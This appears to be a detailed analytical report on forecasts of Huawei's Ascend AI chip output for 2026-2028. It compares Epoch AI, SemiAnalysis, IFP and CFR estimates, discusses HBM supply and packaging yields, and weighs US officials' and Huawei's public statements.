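Epoch AI has several reasons for thinking the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. In the purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies for HBM, which needs very short connections. The chip has as much memory as the 910C, 128 gigabytes, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes per second. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. SemiAnalysis put CXMT's total capacity in September 2025 at a little over 250,000 wafers a month, and expected only 5,000 a month to go to HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a custom design that is neither standard LPDDR nor standard HBM.

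Slower memory does little to slow the 950PR in the job Huawei designed it for, which is processing a user's prompt. The chip processes all the words of the prompt together, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. Generating the answer requires a chip to read the model's stored values again for every new word, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Huawei can therefore save its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

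Supply of the cheaper memory seems to be growing too. CXMT announced in September 2026 that it was mass-producing a new generation of memory and unveiled two larger LPDDR chips, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

The 950PR accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasts. They nearly agree on Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis thought it would support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI thinks it will support 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafer starts from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's 2026 total would be 750,000, slightly below its 2025 estimate. Without smuggled memory as well, it would be about 520,000. SemiAnalysis was therefore broadly right about HBM but wrong to expect that Huawei wouldn't sell a chip without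 it.

### What remains of the stockpile

Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 10.4 million stacks of foreign HBM. To estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make with them, it subtracts the stacks used for about 300,000 910Bs, at four each, and 610,000 910Cs, at eight each. The finished chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but at an 80% packaging yield Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000.

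This result is the difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the assumptions move it a lot. At a packaging yield of 75%, the remaining memory would support about 215,000 chips. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks that reached China instead of 80%, the remaining memory would support 150,000.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs to account for memory smuggled in 2025. It assumes that Huawei used this memory in that year's 910Cs and so saved an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026. But the 910Cs that TechInsights opened contained HBM2E, and no teardown has shown that the chip can use the newer kinds of memory that Epoch AI assumes were smuggled.

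### The 950DT and the SuperCluster

Epoch AI forecasts a year's supply of 1.07 million units across the two 950 chips, but only 320,000 of them are 950DTs, the chip Huawei specified for the Atlas 950 SuperCluster. A full SuperCluster uses 524,000 chips, so a year's supply of 950DTs would fill about three fifths of one. DeepSeek's planned installation of at least 160,000 would take at least half of that supply.

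Even the figure of 320,000 chips depends on Huawei fitting less memory than Xu announced. Epoch AI assumes that every 950DT made in 2026 is a 96-gigabyte version, which Huawei's documentation lists with the same memory bandwidth as the 144-gigabyte one, 4 terabytes per second. Both versions have four stacks of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the smaller one uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-die stacks. If Huawei used the same amount of memory to make only the 144-gigabyte version, it would have about 213,000 chips.

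The estimate for Chinese HBM also depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI uses year-end wafer rates and a five-month lag, which together cut the 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

### Computing power and the years to 2028

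The 1.5 million Huawei chips that Epoch AI estimates have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia in 2026. At the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's total. These figures compare theoretical peak performance, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

Each 910C counts for more in this total than each of the newer 950s. Epoch AI compares most chips by their speed in FP8, and a 950 has half the power of an H100 in that format. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it in a 16-bit format, in which it has about 0.8 of an H100's power. The 430,000 older chips, built with Korean memory, therefore provide almost two fifths of Huawei's computing power for 2026. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to be gone by the end of the year.

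For 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI models only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. In its model, CXMT's wafer starts for HBM rise to 55,000 a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, while Huawei's share of the output falls to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Huawei's production with Chinese HBM reaches just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about eight times the 2026 level but 1% of Nvidia's. If all of these chips were Ascend 960s, each about equal to an H100, they would be roughly enough for one Atlas 960 SuperCluster.

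This projection leaves out smuggled HBM and any chips with cheaper memory, so it isn't a forecast of everything Huawei will make. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later Ascends would follow the 950PR in using slower memory. AsiaOne reported that Huawei has since announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If that chip also does without HBM, total output could be well above the projection, as it was in 2026. Bringing the 960DT forward to early 2027 does less for output, because that chip needs HBM too. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up.

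SMIC's yields could become a tighter limit as memory supply grows. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3 and the 970 to move to N+4, which would fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and either would use more of SMIC's wafers per chip. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to need two rounds of patterning on more layers than N+3 and to leave less margin for error.

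## What US officials, congressional witnesses and Huawei have said

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of US export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". This is the best-known official estimate, and it is about a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give for the same year. Six months after his testimony, other US officials reportedly believed that Huawei could make a few million in 2026. Most of the people who quote such numbers in Washington have a policy to defend, and the basis for either estimate doesn't seem to be public.

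### Kessler's 200,000

Kessler was answering Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently said that China could make 200,000 AI chips. According to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Huizenga asked whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's advanced ones. Kessler replied that it was the government's assessment of Huawei's Ascends, and that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies in China.

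Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, called Kessler's upper limit of 200,000 chips "a surprisingly small number". Kessler warned the subcommittee not to take "too much comfort" from the figure, because China was investing huge amounts and "catching up quickly". He also said that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). Some coverage presented his upper limit as a forecast, including Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), which reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". None of these reports gives a method for the estimate. Kessler offered no newer figure in his prepared statement to the House in July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

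IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's limit. The count covers the whole Chinese market of about 4 million cards, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei's statements don't resolve the discrepancy. Xu said in September 2025 that the company had deployed more than 300 SuperPoDs. Three hundred full ones would hold about 115,000 chips, which is below Kessler's limit.

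Kessler may have counted something narrower than IDC did. The explanations that follow are inferences from the numbers, and no source confirms any of them.

He may have meant only chips with SMIC-made dies, because he spoke of "production capacity", and dies that TSMC made in earlier years aren't part of China's capacity. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to produce 7,000 wafers a month in 2025. If all of them carried 910C dies and 75% of packages survived assembly, a die yield of about 8% would have been enough for 200,000 chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites estimates of Ascend yields between 5% and 20%, so 8% is possible. At the 30% yield that two banks gave, the same wafers would have supplied about 750,000 chips.

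Kessler must have included the stockpile of foreign memory, at least if he meant finished 910Cs. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT made only 40,000 stacks of HBM in 2025. A 910C needs eight of the stacks Huawei had been using, so China's own HBM would have been enough for fewer than 10,000 chips.

The date of the estimate may also matter, because Kessler testified before the middle of the year and Commerce may have expected Huawei to run short of memory sooner than it did. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even people familiar with Huawei's plans then expected only 300,000 to 400,000 chips. It is less likely that the government didn't know about the TSMC-made dies, because officials had told Gregory Allen of CSIS about more than two million of them by March 2025. The best explanation seems to be that Kessler's figure was an estimate of SMIC's output at very poor yields,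 but he could also have been wrong.

Kessler had reason to give both a low number and a warning. The low number suggested that his bureau's controls were working, and the warning gave Congress a reason to keep funding them. In July 2026 he asked to increase the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

### The 1–2% in Feith's testimony

David Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow and former technology director at the National Security Council, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. In his written testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he said that Huawei would probably produce only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States that year. He took this from IFP, which had estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents and US output at 6.89 million. The US figure counts chips that American companies design, most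 of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The B300 is an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and IFP counts a 910C as one-fifth of a B300.

IFP took its 2026 figures from other sources rather than modeling Huawei's production. The low figure comes from SemiAnalysis's forecast and the high one from Bloomberg's report of Huawei's plan. The high figure equals the plan's 1.6 million dies, with each die counted as a tenth of a B300. For 2025, IFP collected five estimates, including one from the Commerce Department, that ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. Kessler's upper limit of 200,000 910Cs equals exactly 40,000 B300-equivalents, so it seems to be the bottom of IFP's range.

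Epoch AI puts Huawei at just under 4% for 2026. Converting IFP's figures to H100-equivalents, at about 3.8 per B300, allows a direct comparison with Epoch's estimate.

| | IFP, October 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, in H100-equivalents | 235,000 to 606,000 | 880,000 |
| Compared with | All US-designed AI chips | Nvidia's chips |
| Size of that total, in H100-equivalents | 26.1 million | 23 million |
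| Huawei's output as a share | 0.9% to 2.3% | 3.8% |

Most of the gap between Epoch AI's and IFP's estimates comes from the 950PR, which adds 380,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's total. Without it, that total would be 500,000, well inside IFP's range. The forecasts IFP used date from September 2025 and include no 950PRs. The choice of comparison explains little of the gap, since Epoch AI's estimate would still be 3.4% of IFP's 26.1 million. The conversion for the 910C also matters little. IFP counts each chip as about 0.76 of an H100, and Epoch AI counts it as 0.8.

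The estimate Feith quoted was eight months old and left out the 950PR, the chip Huawei expected to sell most of. Feith himself said the chip had been on the market for three months and was still slower than an H100. IFP had also acknowledged that most forecasts of Chinese production were based on models of factory capacity, and that there was no direct evidence that China had ever made Huawei's AI chips domestically.

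A low estimate supported the policy arguments of both IFP and Feith. IFP was arguing against the sale of Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down Blackwell, to China, and its case depended partly on Huawei being unable to fill the gap if the US refused. Feith was urging the Senate to pass a package of export-control bills, and said Huawei's weakness showed that the existing controls worked.

### The Council on Foreign Relations scenarios

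Feith took his comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips from McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. McGuire published his analysis in December 2025, just after the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. He wanted the decision reversed, and argued that Huawei would stay far behind even if it made many more chips than he expected.

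| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, generous scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous scenario | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls despite its rising output because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculated that Huawei could make 100 times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 and still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

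McGuire's generous scenario for 2025 was 800,000 chips. He called that double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 three months earlier. He also said SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which looks like its forecast for 2026. The mistake barely affects his argument about Nvidia. His estimate of two million chips for 2026 is higher than Epoch AI's 1.5 million, and both estimates put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

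McGuire calculated that his scenario would give Huawei enough 950s for about 600 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs by the end of 2027, and compared them with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. If all the 950s were the DT version, 600 SuperPoDs would make nine full SuperClusters, so Huawei could still deliver everything on its roadmap while falling far short of Nvidia.

#### What the 950's specifications mean

McGuire also pointed out that both 950 chips score lower than the older 910C on total processing performance, the measure US export rules use. He took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips at scale, and perhaps that TSMC had made nearly all the 910Bs and 910Cs.

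The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value it processes. Xu rated a SuperPoD of 384 910Cs at 300 petaflops in 16-bit numbers, or about 780 trillion operations per second per chip, which gives the 910C a score of about 12,500. The 950's one petaflop in 8-bit numbers gives it a score of 8,000, about a third less. However, that petaflop is for FP8, a floating-point format that the 910C doesn't support natively. On paper, a 950 running a model in FP8 is about 28% faster than a 910C running it in 16-bit numbers, and the 950 reaches two petaflops in 4-bit numbers. The 950DT also has a quarter more memory bandwidth than the 910C. McGuire acknowledged in an appendix that his measure leaves out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, though he thought that including them would favour Nvidia.

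On this reading, Huawei traded some 16-bit performance for newer number formats and smaller dies that SMIC can make in larger numbers. Epoch AI adds that Huawei used part of the smaller die for hardware that makes the chip easier to program, like Nvidia's. Both readings assume that SMIC has trouble with large dies. McGuire expected this to keep Huawei's output low, but a design with smaller dies could raise it.

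The 950PR has since gone on sale, which counts against the idea that SMIC can hardly make Ascends. It uses a new die, so Huawei can't be making it from its stock of older TSMC dies. Unless Huawei has found another foreign manufacturer, the new dies are made in China.

### The argument that Washington underrates Huawei

Some White House officials took the opposite view. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had studied Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 910Cs, before deciding to allow H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware, they concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, though Huawei reportedly planned only 600,000. They also thought the CloudMatrix performed as well as Nvidia's comparable system. If they were right, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips to China would do little to hold it back and would give Huawei the market.

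John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, disputed this in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that the CloudMatrix matches Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips, and that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C in volume without TSMC. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

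The officials' number is very hard to believe because of the memory it would require. Two million 910Cs need 16 million stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis thinks China stockpiled 13 million in total, and Huawei had already used much of that. An estimate based on processor dies alone could reach a few million, and SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make more than five million chips if memory were unlimited. The officials may have reasoned this way, but that is a guess.

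There is a better case that Washington underrates Huawei. Kessler's limit for 2025 was a quarter of what IDC later counted, and the forecasts behind IFP's estimate left out a chip that Huawei was months from launching. People who assumed that the obvious shortage would stop Huawei were wrong about how it would respond. These errors support estimates higher than Kessler's or IFP's, but not as high as a few million 910Cs.

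Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company has "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia wants permission to sell more there, and a strong Huawei helps its case. His statement is also about market share, which Huawei can gain without making more chips if export rules and Chinese restrictions shut Nvidia out. Nvidia's access could change again, because the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at the House hearing in July 2026, according to Legis1.

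### What Huawei has said about supply

Xu spoke about supply at a press roundtable during Huawei's conference in September 2026. *华为轮值董事长* (梁, 2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, contains the questions and answers. Xu said Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce, which was far from enough for the Chinese market, and had sent only very small quantities abroad. He expected global supply and demand for AI chips to balance in about 2029, and China to take somewhat longer.

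When a journalist asked which stages of production were holding Ascend back, Xu said the whole industry had been unprepared for the surge in AI, and gave the high prices of memory and optical modules as examples. He didn't single out SMIC or any other supplier. He said meeting demand would depend on the Chinese industry as a whole.

Xu said the 950PR had reached the market in volumes that were "not large", and that systems built from the 950DT were still in testing, with volume supply due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. TechNode reported from the same conference that 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. The two accounts are consistent if the first customers have small installations. In Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026, half are 950PRs and another fifth are 950DTs. If Xu's description was accurate, the estimate will be too high unless Huawei ships most of those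 950s in the last few months of the year.

The shortage seems likely to last. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told the same journalists that he expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training very large models within two years, each needing a system of around 200,000 chips. Six such systems would take 1.2 million chips, nearly four times the number of 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

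#### The 1,000 supernodes

Huawei's closest figure to a delivery count is David Wang's statement that it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. That would be about 384,000 chips if every system held 384, but AsiaOne noted that Wang didn't state their size. At the roundtable, Xu said that the 910C supernode had reached 384 chips and that Huawei had delivered more than a thousand supernodes. He had described 384 as a maximum the year before, so some of the systems may be smaller.

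The number of customers suggests that many of the systems are smaller than full size. By September 2025 Huawei had deployed just over 300 systems to about 20 customers, or around 15 each. Over the following year it added roughly 700 systems and 350 customers, or at most about two systems per new customer. If all 700 were full size, they would contain about 270,000 chips.

The total is compatible with the larger estimates but doesn't confirm them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei had made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. If Huawei delivered only about 1,000 supernodes, at least 226,000 of those chips would have had to go into ordinary servers or into stock. Huawei sells such servers but hasn't said how many.

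Huawei can benefit from reporting either large shipments or a shortage. Large shipments reassure customers deciding whether to rely on Ascend. A shortage presses suppliers to build more factories, which Xu openly asked them to do, and makes the chips look sought after. Huawei's leaders haven't always described the market the same way, and in November 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). Xu's comment on the 950PR is more persuasive than most of these statements because Huawei gains little from admitting that its newest chip has been slow to reach customers.
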